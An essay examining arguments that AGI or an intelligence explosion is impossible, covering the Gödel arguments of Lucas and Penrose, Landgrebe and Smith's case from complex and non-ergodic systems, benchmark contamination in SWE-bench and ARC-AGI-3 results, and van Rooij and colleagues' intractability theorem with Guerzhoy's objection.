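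Some fallible machines that correct themselves escape Gödel's results, although Lucas also claims that such machines would still be subject to them. One simple example works through a list of all programs and, for each one, accepts the statement "this program never stops". Meanwhile it runs the programs side by side and withdraws the statement about any program that stops. It eventually withdraws every false statement and keeps all the true ones. These include the Gödel sentence of every consistent formal system, since each such sentence states that some program never stops.

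Gödel's theorem doesn't forbid this, because it applies only to sets of statements that a program can list, and no program can list exactly the statements that this machine keeps permanently. The machine can never determine which of the statements it currently accepts are final, and some of them are always false, so it would be a very poor mathematician. But it accepts Gödel sentences without establishing that any system is consistent, because it can accept a false statement and retract it later. Real mathematicians also often make mistakes that they later correct.

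### Penrose's version

Penrose begins more cautiously than Lucas. In *Shadows of the Mind* he argues that no formal system that people could know to be sound captures their mathematical reasoning, and Chalmers agrees. Penrose then has to rule out a system that captures this reasoning and is sound, but that people could not know to be sound. He argues that people could check its axioms and rules one by one, and would surely not be relying on rules they found dubious. Chalmers answers that a simulated brain would not look like a list of axioms and rules. Logicians can always construct a matching list, but some of its rules may be as complicated as the brain itself.

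Penrose's second argument tries to avoid this inspection. In outline, it is:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's powers of reasoning.
2. She knows that she is sound, so on this supposition F is sound. So is F′, which is F together with the supposition itself.
3. She concludes that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
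5. But she used only her own reasoning and the supposition, and F′ contains both, so F′ can prove it.
6. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture her reasoning, and neither does any other formal system.

In this argument, the knowledge of consistency enters at step 2. The mathematician doesn't need to examine F, but she must be certain of her own soundness. Chalmers thought this argument was much better than its predecessors and at first saw no decisive objection to it. Largely through discussions with Daryl McCullough, he came to believe that the problem lies in the mathematician's certainty that she is sound.

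His proof concerns any reasoner, whether or not it is a computer. Write B(A) for "the reasoner believes A". Suppose that the reasoner can do ordinary arithmetic and simple logic, that whenever it can establish A it can also establish B(A), and that it knows these things about itself. Suppose also that it is certain of its own consistency. Gödel's construction supplies a sentence G that is equivalent to "not B(G)", and the reasoner can then argue as follows:

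1. If I believed G, I would also believe B(G).
2. Since G is equivalent to "not B(G)", I would believe "not B(G)" as well, and would be inconsistent.
3. I am consistent, so I do not believe G.
4. That is equivalent to G, so G is true.

The reasoner now believes G, so by its own steps 1 and 2 it is inconsistent. This contradiction follows from its certainty that it is sound, without the assumption that it is a machine. Penrose's contradiction is therefore no reason to reject that assumption. Chalmers concludes that people may well be sound but cannot know it beyond all doubt.

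Penrose (1996) replied that the paradox arises only if beliefs can be about anything. He restricts the argument to statements that a particular program never stops. "I do not believe G" is not a statement of this type, so the reasoner never has to judge it. He describes a system that asserts exactly the true statements of this type and can trust itself without contradiction. This example shows that certainty about one's own soundness can be coherent within limits, but the system is infallible by stipulation and, as Penrose notes, not computational. The example gives no reason to think human mathematicians have such certainty, and step 2 still requires that they do.

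Penrose distinguishes ordinary slips, which mathematicians can correct, from results they regard as "unassailable". McDermott objects that Penrose never makes clear what "unassailable" means. Without some independent test, a mathematician in 1885 could have regarded Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem as unassailable, though Heawood showed in 1890 that it was flawed.

Penrose also concludes that if mathematical understanding is not computable, the brain must use a physical process that no computer can simulate. He suggests a quantum-gravity process in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. Chalmers's reply to Bringsjord about physical devices applies here too. Even if Penrose is right, engineers might build the same process into an artificial system. That system would not be a Turing machine, but it could still be more intelligent than people.

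### What Gödel claimed

In the Mind Matters interview, Bringsjord said of an intelligence explosion that "Gödel said this is not possible". This can be checked against the lecture Gödel gave to the American Mathematical Society on 26 December 1951 (the date is from *The Ethics of Logic*). Gödel concluded that either the human mind, even within pure mathematics, "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are problems about whole-number solutions to equations that are absolutely unsolvable, meaning no human proof could ever settle them.

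The argument concerns an idealised mathematician who has unlimited time and never makes a mistake. If no machine can produce exactly the statements she can prove, the first alternative holds. If some machine can, those statements are the theorems of a consistent formal system. That system's Gödel sentence is true, but she can't prove it. She can't disprove it either, because she never proves anything false, so the second alternative holds.

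Gödel called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact". Koellner reports that Gödel was convinced of the first alternative and thought the second false, but did not believe he could prove either belief. He hoped that a solution to the paradoxes about concepts such as truth would one day yield a proof that the mind is not a machine. Bringsjord is therefore right about which way Gödel leaned, but wrong to present that view as a mathematical result. The disjunction also concerns what people can prove, not what machines can build. Gödel's private view would rule out a machine that matched the idealised mathematician in every respect, but would allow machines that improve far beyond actual people in nearly all respects.

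*The Problematic Nature of Gödel’s Disjunctions* (2020) objects even to the disjunction, on the grounds that purely mathematical theorems cannot by themselves decide a question that is not purely mathematical. Koellner derives the disjunction rigorously from his axioms, but these include the assumption that everything the idealised mind proves is true. Mathematics doesn't establish that there is a definite fact about what such a mind could prove.

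### Bishop's humanity gap

The computer scientist Mark Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, uses Penrose's argument as one of three grounds for a permanent "humanity gap" between minds and computers. The other two are that computers lack consciousness and that they lack genuine understanding. He expects computers to keep improving at many tasks, but argues that a person working with a future AI will always be more powerful than that AI alone, and that the singularity will therefore never come.

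Two of these grounds, understanding and consciousness, do not concern performance. Bishop's argument about understanding relies on John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese converses perfectly in it by following a program's instructions. The man's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so if he lacks understanding, this does not limit what he can do. Similarly, a lack of consciousness could make an AI less powerful only if consciousness affects behaviour.

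Bishop acknowledges that the argument from Gödel's theorem has drawn extensive criticism, and he does not defend it in detail. If it succeeds, the person brings to the team the ability to recognise certain arithmetical truths that the AI cannot prove. This would make the team better at one peculiar task, but not at designing drugs or running a company. In those fields, a less able partner helps only if the team can tell when to listen to that partner. Even if the team always had some small advantage, the AI alone could still be far more capable than any person alone.

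### Machines that contribute to mathematics

In the same 2022 interview, Bringsjord argued that mathematicians reason about infinite sets, and that an infinite object cannot go into an algorithm. If their work were algorithmic, he said, someone should produce the algorithm so that AI systems could make meaningful contributions to mathematics alongside people. He said this had "never happened." He also thought a machine had "no chance" of working out and explaining how many apples to add to three and five to reach the seventh prime number. Current language models easily find the answer, nine, and explain that the seventh prime is 17.

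The point about infinite sets rests on confusing an object with a proof about it. Mathematicians can't hold an infinite set in their heads either. They study such sets through finite proofs, which a program can also write and check. The word "never" was also inaccurate in 2022, because a theorem-proving program by William McCune had settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996.

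The evidence against Bringsjord has since become much stronger. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, and had then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The corrections can hardly account for a rise of that size. Still, the people who set these problems already had answers to them, so solving them all demonstrates ability but does not contribute to mathematics.

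New results are a better test of Bringsjord's claim. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model on 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include a result on where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie and a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of geometric objects. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the one in the manuscript, but they don't have to trust the model's reasoning. The manuscripts without a Lean proof lack this guarantee, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI warned these results could contain errors. Even if many of them are wrong, Bringsjord's claim fails, because a single new and correct result of some interest would be enough to refute it.

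None of this settles the argument from Gödel's theorem. Every result with a Lean proof is a theorem of a formal system, and a simple program that listed all the system's proofs would eventually reach it, though perhaps not in the lifetime of the universe. The 722 manuscripts therefore cannot show that a machine has gone beyond the limit Gödel proved. Published human mathematics doesn't show that people have gone beyond it either, because nearly all of it can be written as proofs in standard set theory, which is also a formal system. Lucas and Penrose make a claim about what a mathematician could do in principle, and, as with computational classes, no finite record can settle it. For the same reason, the lack of machine contributions that Bringsjord complained of in 2022 would not have supported the argument even if it had been real.

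## The argument that the human mind cannot be modelled

Another argument for impossibility holds that nobody will ever obtain a mathematical model of the human mind. Its defenders accept that the mind is part of the physical world, and that a computer could run such a model if anyone had one. Unlike the arguments of Lucas and Penrose, theirs does not depend on finding something that people can do and machines cannot. Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist who founded an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, first made the case at length in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025). *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) defends the argument against critics and against the recent successes of AI.

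They conclude that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general cognitive abilities of a crow, let alone a person, and that faster hardware would make no difference. A computer executes algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model, so without an adequate model, a faster computer only produces wrong answers sooner.

### From complex systems to impossibility

Slightly simplified, the book's argument is:

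1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to that of people.
2. The only way to engineer such intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system in software requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. Therefore AGI is impossible.

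Landgrebe and Smith extend this conclusion to the intelligence explosion. A machine that designs better machines would, at least at first, have to persuade people to help it with a series of difficult projects, and they think only an AGI could do that. This extension is doubtful, because AI companies already want better AI and need no persuading. A system that was excellent at designing AI but poor at most other things could start the process with their help.

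The book uses "complex" in a technical sense, as the opposite of a "logic system" such as a clock, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. It lists seven marks of a complex system. The system's parts, and the kinds of parts it has, change over time. Different parts interact in different ways, and several physical forces act on them at once. Energy from outside keeps the system away from equilibrium, and its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting. It is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. It is also non-ergodic, which is the property the 2026 essay concentrates on.

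In the book, Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three senses of "impossible": beyond present technology, contrary to the laws of physics, and ruled out by mathematics. They say they mainly mean the third, and they give the halting problem as an example. They also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine.

### What "non-ergodic" means

Ergodicity concerns two ways of taking an average. Someone can roll one die a million times and average the results, or roll a million dice once each and average those. Both averages come to about 3.5. A process is ergodic if the average over time along a single history equals the average over all possible histories. For a quantity *X* that varies with time *t*, this means

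lim (*T* → ∞) (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* = E[*X*],

where the left side is the long-run average along one history and E[*X*] is the average over all of them. A process is non-ergodic if the two averages differ, or if the average along one history never settles down. Suppose someone tosses a coin once and, depending on the result, leaves a lamp on for ever or off for ever. Averaged over the two possible histories, the lamp is on half the time, but in neither history is it on half the time.

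Landgrebe and Smith take a less obvious example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The expected factor per round is

(1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05,

which looks like growth of 5% a round. But a player who plays for a long time will win about half the rounds and lose about half. A win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical factor per round is

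√0.9 ≈ 0.949,

a loss of about 5%.

Both figures are correct. If many players each start with $100, the four equally likely results after two rounds are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, yet three of the four results are losses. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. Only about one player in seven is ahead, and a very few enormous fortunes account for the high average. Using the average over all players to predict one player's result would usually be badly wrong.

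Yet a few lines of arithmetic are enough to model this non-ergodic process. Given a long enough record of one player's results, a program could estimate the two factors and their frequencies, then calculate the chance of any level of wealth after any number of rounds. This works because the rule that changes the player's wealth is the same in every round, even though the wealth itself never settles into a steady pattern.

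Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this point and answer that the example "does not generalise to real complex systems", which in their view lack recurrent patterns. But if some non-ergodic processes are easy to model, non-ergodicity alone cannot make the mind impossible to model. Their argument then depends on the claim that minds lack usable patterns, which no theorem about ergodicity establishes. Human behaviour has many patterns, from grammar to shopping habits. Landgrebe and Smith themselves describe large language models as computable partial models of a complex system that get syntax mostly right. Experiments are needed to find out how far such patterns extend and whether they are enough for general intelligence.

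Their own example supports the same point. They say the particles in a bottle of water at rest move ergodically, and that heating or shaking the bottle makes the motion non-ergodic. Nobody can predict the path of each molecule in a heated bottle, but engineers can predict quite accurately how long a kettle will take to boil, because they need only the mass of the water, its temperature and the power of the heating element.

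### Why training data might never be enough

Landgrebe and Smith connect ergodicity to AI through the theory of machine learning. In supervised learning, a program receives *n* examples, each with an input *xᵢ* and a correct output *yᵢ*. It searches for a function *f* that makes the average error on those examples small:

(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*),

where ℓ measures how wrong each answer is. The aim is a small error on new cases too. The usual mathematical guarantees cover new cases only if they come from the same probability distribution as the examples, meaning that each kind of case is as likely to turn up later as it was in training. A spam filter trained on last year's mail has no such guarantee this year if the spammers have changed their methods.

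Landgrebe and Smith claim that AI is always in the position of that filter. They argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are both complex and non-ergodic, so the situations a machine meets in use will never come from the distribution it was trained on, and no sample of past behaviour will be adequate. Their objection concerns the data, not the amount of computation that learning would take, which is the subject of a separate argument.

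The objection is right that there is no guarantee, but a method without a guarantee may still work. Newton used observations of planets and moons, and experiments with colliding bodies, to formulate his laws of motion and gravity. Engineers later used the same laws to steer spacecraft, which were absent from the data of Newton's time. The laws still applied because they describe regularities that stay the same when circumstances change. Whether a learning program has found such regularities depends on the program and the task, and cannot be determined from the difference between the two distributions alone.

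People face the same difficulty, since a child also learns from a limited past and then lives in a world that keeps changing. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain can respond adequately to such changes without preparation, and that this is what they mean by intelligence. If so, at least one physical system copes with shifting distributions, and they have to explain why no engineered system could do the same. The missing guarantee cannot be the reason, because brains have no guarantee either.

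Landgrebe and Smith apply the point to conversation, arguing that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to reply appropriately in any given conversation. Ernie Lepore, a philosopher who recommended their book, put it more bluntly: "every dialogue is different. The old patterns never work." Conversations do differ, but a learner does not need to have met every case. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the best human players although it had seen only a tiny fraction of the possible positions. Landgrebe and Smith accept that it found strategies absent from its examples, but attribute this to the fixed rules of the game. Conversation has no complete rulebook, yet language models now sustain long exchanges on subjects their makers never chose, which would be impossible if old patterns never worked.

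### Universal approximation and the simulated brain

People who expect AGI sometimes appeal to the universal approximation theorems, which several mathematicians proved around 1989. An artificial neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and the strengths of the connections between units determine the output. The theorems apply to continuous functions on a closed and bounded region, such as all pairs of numbers between 0 and 1. For each such function and any margin of error, however small, some network with a single layer of units between input and output stays within that margin everywhere in the region. The reason is easy to see when there is only one input. One unit can produce a smooth step up and another a step down, which together make a bump. Enough narrow bumps of the right heights can closely approximate any continuous curve.

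If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what that person does, the theorems seem to imply that some network could reproduce it. Landgrebe and Smith make three objections:

- The theorems show that a suitable network exists, but not that training on finite data will find it.
- They cover fixed, bounded regions, while natural systems have open and shifting ones.
- They presuppose a stable function to approximate, and a non-ergodic process may not supply one.

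The first objection is right, and it is enough to show that universal approximation cannot prove that AGI is achievable. The third is weaker. A person may answer the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday, but something has changed in between, and the function can take the person's whole history as part of its input. If some randomness remains, the function can give a probability for each possible response. Including the history makes the range of possible inputs enormous and the function harder to learn, so the first objection still applies.

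A deeper reply to Landgrebe and Smith comes from physics. According to the Church–Turing thesis, from the 1930s, a Turing machine can compute whatever a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle, now usually called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. Ordinary Turing machines cannot do this for quantum systems in Deutsch's strict sense, so he introduced the universal quantum computer, which could. The brain is a finite physical system, so if the principle is true, such a computer could simulate a brain.

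Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They add that it guarantees a simulation only if one already has the right equations and the initial state. For a brain, that would mean specifying the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the environment that exchanges energy and information with them, and nobody can measure this. Finally, they argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single history of a non-ergodic system, and would not predict an open environment.

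That last point sets the wrong standard. A person walking through a city cannot predict it either, and a simulation of that person, connected to cameras and motors, would only have to respond as well as the person does. The point about measurement is stronger, because it makes copying a particular brain down to its particles hopeless in practice. But Landgrebe and Smith say they do not claim that a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once its dynamics are known. They assert the "in-practice unobtainability of relevant models". So on their view, a program that behaves like a person may well exist, unlike one that solves the halting problem, although they think nobody will ever find it.

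Ragnar Fjelland, a philosopher at the University of Bergen, accepts their case against AGI and gives another reason to doubt the inference from "physical" to "computable". Following the philosopher Edmund Husserl, he traces the inference to Galileo, who said that the book of nature is written in the language of mathematics and treated whatever mathematics could not describe as unreal. Fjelland considers this metaphysics, and thinks modern science inherited it along with Galileo's physics. He is right that treating Deutsch's principle as established science means taking a philosophical position. But doubts about the principle do not show that computers cannot model brains. They also leave open whether a machine must reproduce everything a brain does to be as intelligent.

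Fjelland disagrees with the book's title. He thinks machines without general intelligence may still come to rule the world in a looser sense, because people who rely on them lose their skills. In one of his examples, the crew of a passenger ship trusted a faulty satellite navigation system for about thirty hours and ran aground.

### Impossible, or beyond present mathematics

The computer scientist William Rapaport, who works at the same university as Smith, makes the most direct objection to premise 4. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes two claims:

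- No *currently known* mathematical method can model complex systems in the way AGI requires.
- No such method *could* exist.

Rapaport argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert the second claim but support only the first. The proof about the halting problem derives a contradiction from the assumption that a solution exists, and the book contains no comparable proof about models of the brain. Rapaport also collects passages in which they say only that no "existing form of mathematics" or "known type" of model will work. By their own classification, this limitation is closer to technical impossibility than to mathematical impossibility.

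Landgrebe and Smith address the possibility of new mathematics. They say it would take discoveries more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and that physicists as eminent as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that no such advance would ever come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and says that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either. The comparison with perpetual motion fails for a similar reason. Well-tested physical laws rule out a machine that produces energy from nothing, but nobody has identified a law that rules out a good enough model of intelligent behaviour.

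The book also contains a short deductive argument that no computer program can adequately model a complex system, because every program is a process of a logic system, namely the computer it runs on. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, objects that this confuses what a model is made of with what it is a model of. A weather forecast runs on reliable chips and is still a model of the weather. Simon grants, on other grounds, that some complex systems have no adequate computational model. He notes that some questions about dynamical systems are provably undecidable, but adds that modelling the systems people care about may not require answering them.

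Rapaport's other main objection is that an AGI does not need a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars require the reliability of a mathematical proof. Rapaport answers that human drivers don't have it, and that a self-driving car is good enough once it causes fewer serious accidents than people do. He argues more generally that every model leaves things out, and that a mind that tried to account for everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

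Landgrebe and Smith replied that their argument does not depend on perfection. They said nobody has any idea how to reproduce, "at any level of exactness", even a parrot's response to a new situation while it forages. The book's definitions partly support them, since a model may be approximate and counts as adequate if it meets a given set of requirements. But this reply makes premise 4 harder to defend. The machine now has to cope about as well as people do, mistakes included. To show that no model can meet this requirement, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no program can perform at human level, which is the conclusion they are trying to prove. General limits on predicting complex systems don't show this, because they apply to human predictions too.

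Simon develops this last point into a dilemma about the sense in which people cope with complex systems such as the weather and the stock market. If coping means controlling such systems as well as a perfect model would allow, people do not cope. Nobody knows whether it will be raining on a given street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so a traveller packs both suntan lotion and an umbrella. If coping means getting by with rules of thumb, it does not require an adequate model of the weather, and a computer can follow rules of thumb too. In their response, Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the argument Simon criticises is flawed but denied having made it.

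### Building a mind without modelling a brain

Premise 2 is at least as questionable as premise 4. If engineers can build intelligence without emulating the brain, it does not matter whether anyone can model a brain. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that the only way to the moon is by ladder and that no ladder can be long enough. He also quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said that people can fly even though they still don't understand feathers.

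Predicting what one particular brain will do is different from building something with the same general abilities. Simon illustrates this distinction with hurricanes. Forecasters cannot tell far in advance which houses a given hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes typically do. Similarly, a model might fail to predict what one person will choose in a difficult decision and still make choices as sensible as that person's.

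Even a machine that differed noticeably from every human might count as intelligent. Simon's example is a 1980s drum machine that could not reproduce the fine variations in a human drummer's timing. A critic who said for that reason that its output was not music would have to show that music requires those variations. Similarly, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that general intelligence depends on whatever features of the brain escape modelling.

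Landgrebe and Smith answer that to build a device that meets a requirement, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts whether it will behave as intended. This describes bridge-building reasonably well, but it is a poor description of machine learning. Engineers who train a neural network specify a procedure for adjusting it and a measure of success, and they often cannot predict what the trained network will be able to do. AlphaGo's designers had no model of a Go master's brain and could not have worked out the program's moves themselves. Landgrebe and Smith would call the trained network a model too, since it is a very long equation. But then premise 3 no longer supports their conclusion, because the training procedure can produce an equation that nobody knew how to write.

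As Chalmers pointed out, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and so without a model of a brain. Landgrebe and Smith respond that evolution is itself a complex process that no one can reproduce in a machine. Even if they are right that nobody can rerun evolution in detail, engineers would need only some search that tries variations and keeps what works. Neither non-ergodicity nor chaos settles whether a search that people could feasibly run would be powerful enough.

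Landgrebe and Smith also deny that AlphaGo is intelligent. They adopt the philosopher Max Scheler's definition, under which an organism behaves intelligently when it responds appropriately to a new situation, suddenly and without trial and error. Applied strictly, this definition would exclude much human problem-solving, since scientists and engineers rely heavily on trial and error. But it does suggest checking whether a machine can handle situations unlike those it was trained on.

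### Contaminated benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which developers compare AI systems. Many people take rising benchmark scores as evidence that AI is becoming more general. Landgrebe and Smith reply that many of the scores are unreliable, mainly because of contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. They cite an experiment in which researchers hid a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and some commercial models could still guess it, which is hard to explain unless the question was in their training data. They also invoke Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when people make it their target.

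Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from open-source Python projects. An AI system has to change the code to fix the problem, and the project's own tests determine whether it has succeeded. Developers mostly reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that human reviewers had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using that set too, and it explains why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its staff had examined the problems that models often failed, about 27.6% of the set, and OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions, a strong sign of contamination.

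Contamination makes models look better than they are, while tests that reject correct work make them look worse. The audit covered 138 of the 500 problems and found at least 82 faulty, or about 16% of the whole set. A programmer who solved every problem correctly but couldn't know what the faulty tests required would score at most about 84%. The best models' scores had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. Landgrebe and Smith are right that such a score cannot establish how capable a model is, but only the contamination supports their suggestion that scores are too high.

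Landgrebe and Smith then discuss SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor designed to reduce contamination. Leading models scored about 23% when it came out, while similar models scored more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith admit that part of the gap is due to longer and harder tasks. They do not mention that the best score on SWE-bench Pro later rose to 80.3%.

That figure is also uncertain. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February, but in July 2026 it published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. As a rough calculation, suppose that 30 of every 100 tasks are broken, and that the later model passed all of them and the earlier model none. The later model would still have solved about 50 of the 70 sound tasks, or 72%, and the earlier model 23, or 33%. These assumptions favour Landgrebe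 and Smith as much as possible, yet the success rate on sound tasks still more than doubles. The calculation cannot rule out that contamination explains some of the rise, but the low score at launch no longer supports the view that models fail once someone removes the leaked answers.

Landgrebe and Smith say that flaws in a benchmark do not show that models lack the ability it tests, and that the audits weaken the case for general intelligence in machines but do not prove it impossible. They also acknowledge that models make measurable, if more modest, progress on tests that resist contamination.

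### Unfamiliar tasks

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will prove unable to cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material" (tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes). They expect this to show up in tests with non-ergodic data that developers keep out of training, renew continuously and protect against optimisation. Taken literally, the prediction has already failed, because almost any paragraph a user types is absent from the training data, and models routinely answer such paragraphs. The prediction is more interesting as one about unfamiliar *kinds* of task.

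ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes fairly close to testing this. It places a system in game-like environments without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the environments. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%, according to the foundation's revised paper, *ARC-AGI-3*. Landgrebe and Smith could have cited that score as strong support at the time. In July the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model of that name, from the AI company Anthropic, had scored 30.16%.

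GPT-6 Astra then received two scores on the same day in September, which the foundation published in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It passes the model a description of what is happening, sends back the model's chosen actions and manages how much of the earlier game the model can still see. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which treats models from every company alike. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing context, the information available to a model as it works.

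The lower figure is the right one for comparing Astra with other models, and the difference between the two figures is not progress over time. The higher figure also matters because Landgrebe and Smith's claim covers every possible machine, and a model together with software that manages its context is still a machine. The higher figure would be weaker evidence if OpenAI had tailored those features to this test. Even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with the view that models can only repeat or blend what they have seen. The essay appeared a month after these scores and does not mention them.

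Landgrebe and Smith could reply that every ARC-AGI-3 environment is a logic system. Programmers wrote its rules, which stay fixed, so a player who has worked them out can rely on them. They could also say that companies had six months after the launch to train their models on similar games. Both points are fair, and the foundation does not claim that Astra is an AGI. A household, a hospital ward or a business negotiation has no such fixed rules, and a high score on ARC-AGI-3 does not show that a machine could manage one.

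The reply narrows their prediction, though, from machines failing at new tasks in general to machines failing at new tasks in surroundings that follow no fixed rules. Testing this would require stating in advance which tasks qualify and how well an ordinary person does on them. Landgrebe and Smith specify neither, so they could dismiss any future success by saying the task must have been a logic system after all.

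## The argument that learning human-level intelligence is intractable

Landgrebe and Smith argue that no sample of past behaviour will ever be good enough to train a general intelligence. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that engineers would fail even with perfect data, because the learning would take too much computation. They accept that human cognition is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person can exist, but they deny that anyone could find it by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. In their view, any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human-like only until someone tests it rigorously.

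### Dr. Ingenia's problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as time allows. Each example pairs a situation with something a person does in it. The examples contain no errors or bias, and Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Real engineers have worse data and fewer methods, so van Rooij and colleagues regard their result as a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task.

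To make the task precise, they write each situation *s* as a string of *n* bits and each behaviour as a string of *m* bits. *D* is the probability distribution that the examples come from, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *Bₛ* is the smaller set that people might show in situation *s*. *K* is the amount of memory that Ingenia has for storing a program. The problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is:

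*Given K and a way of sampling from D, find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies*

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

*for situations s that come from D.*

The fraction |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| is the success rate of an algorithm that picks behaviours blindly. δ and ε only have to be non-negligible, meaning at least 1/*nᵈ* for some fixed number *d* when *n* is large. This is a very weak requirement. Suppose that situations are 100 bits long (*n* = 100), half of all behaviours are acceptable in each, and δ and ε both equal 1/*n*. Ingenia then succeeds if one attempt in a hundred produces a program that behaves acceptably 51% of the time.

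### The theorem and its proof

A learning method is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Van Rooij and colleagues call their result the Ingenia Theorem. With its background assumption written in, it is:

*If NP ⊄ BPP, then no learning method with running time O(nᶜ), for any constant c, solves AI-by-Learning.*

NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. BPP is the class that a computer can solve quickly if it is allowed random choices and a small chance of error. Nearly all computer scientists believe that some problems in NP lie outside BPP, though nobody has proved it. On this argument, if they are right, then as situations become more complex, the time needed to find even a slightly human-like program eventually outgrows every fixed power of *n*, whatever the method.

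The proof starts from another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit. The solver has to determine which of two cases holds:

1. Some fast program *M* of length at most *k* always predicts *y* correctly, so Pr[*M*(*x*) = *y*] = 1.
2. No program of length at most *k* does noticeably better than a coin toss, so Pr[*M*(*x*) = *y*] ≤ 1/2 + 2⁻ᵗ for every such program, where *t* is, for example, *n*⁰·⁹⁹.

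The solver knows in advance that one of the two cases holds. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara (2022) proved that a problem of this kind is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even though one case allows perfect prediction and the other allows almost none.

Now suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed. Anyone could then use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour, set *K* = *k*, and run the learning method.
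2. Test the program it produces on fresh pairs.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "case 1". Otherwise answer "case 2".

In case 1 a good program exists, so enough repetitions will almost certainly find one, while in case 2 none exists. The procedure would therefore be fast and nearly always right. This contradicts Hirahara's result, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

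Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that AI systems will be "wrong in exponentially many situations" however much they improve. They apply the theorem to single capacities such as language and reasoning as well as to whole minds. They also don't think engineers could build the capacities separately and combine them, because a fast way of doing that would also be a fast way of building the whole.

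### Human behaviour or any behaviour

The first step of that procedure applies the learning method to pairs that may have nothing to do with people. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024), a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues that the proof fails at this step.

Guerzhoy points out that nothing in the mathematics identifies *D* as human behaviour. If "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection used to test image recognition, the same proof implies that learning to label them is intractable. But in 2012 a neural network learned to do it well. His second example is sorting images by whether their average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof implies that learning this is intractable too, although it is obviously easy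 and success would not depend on luck.

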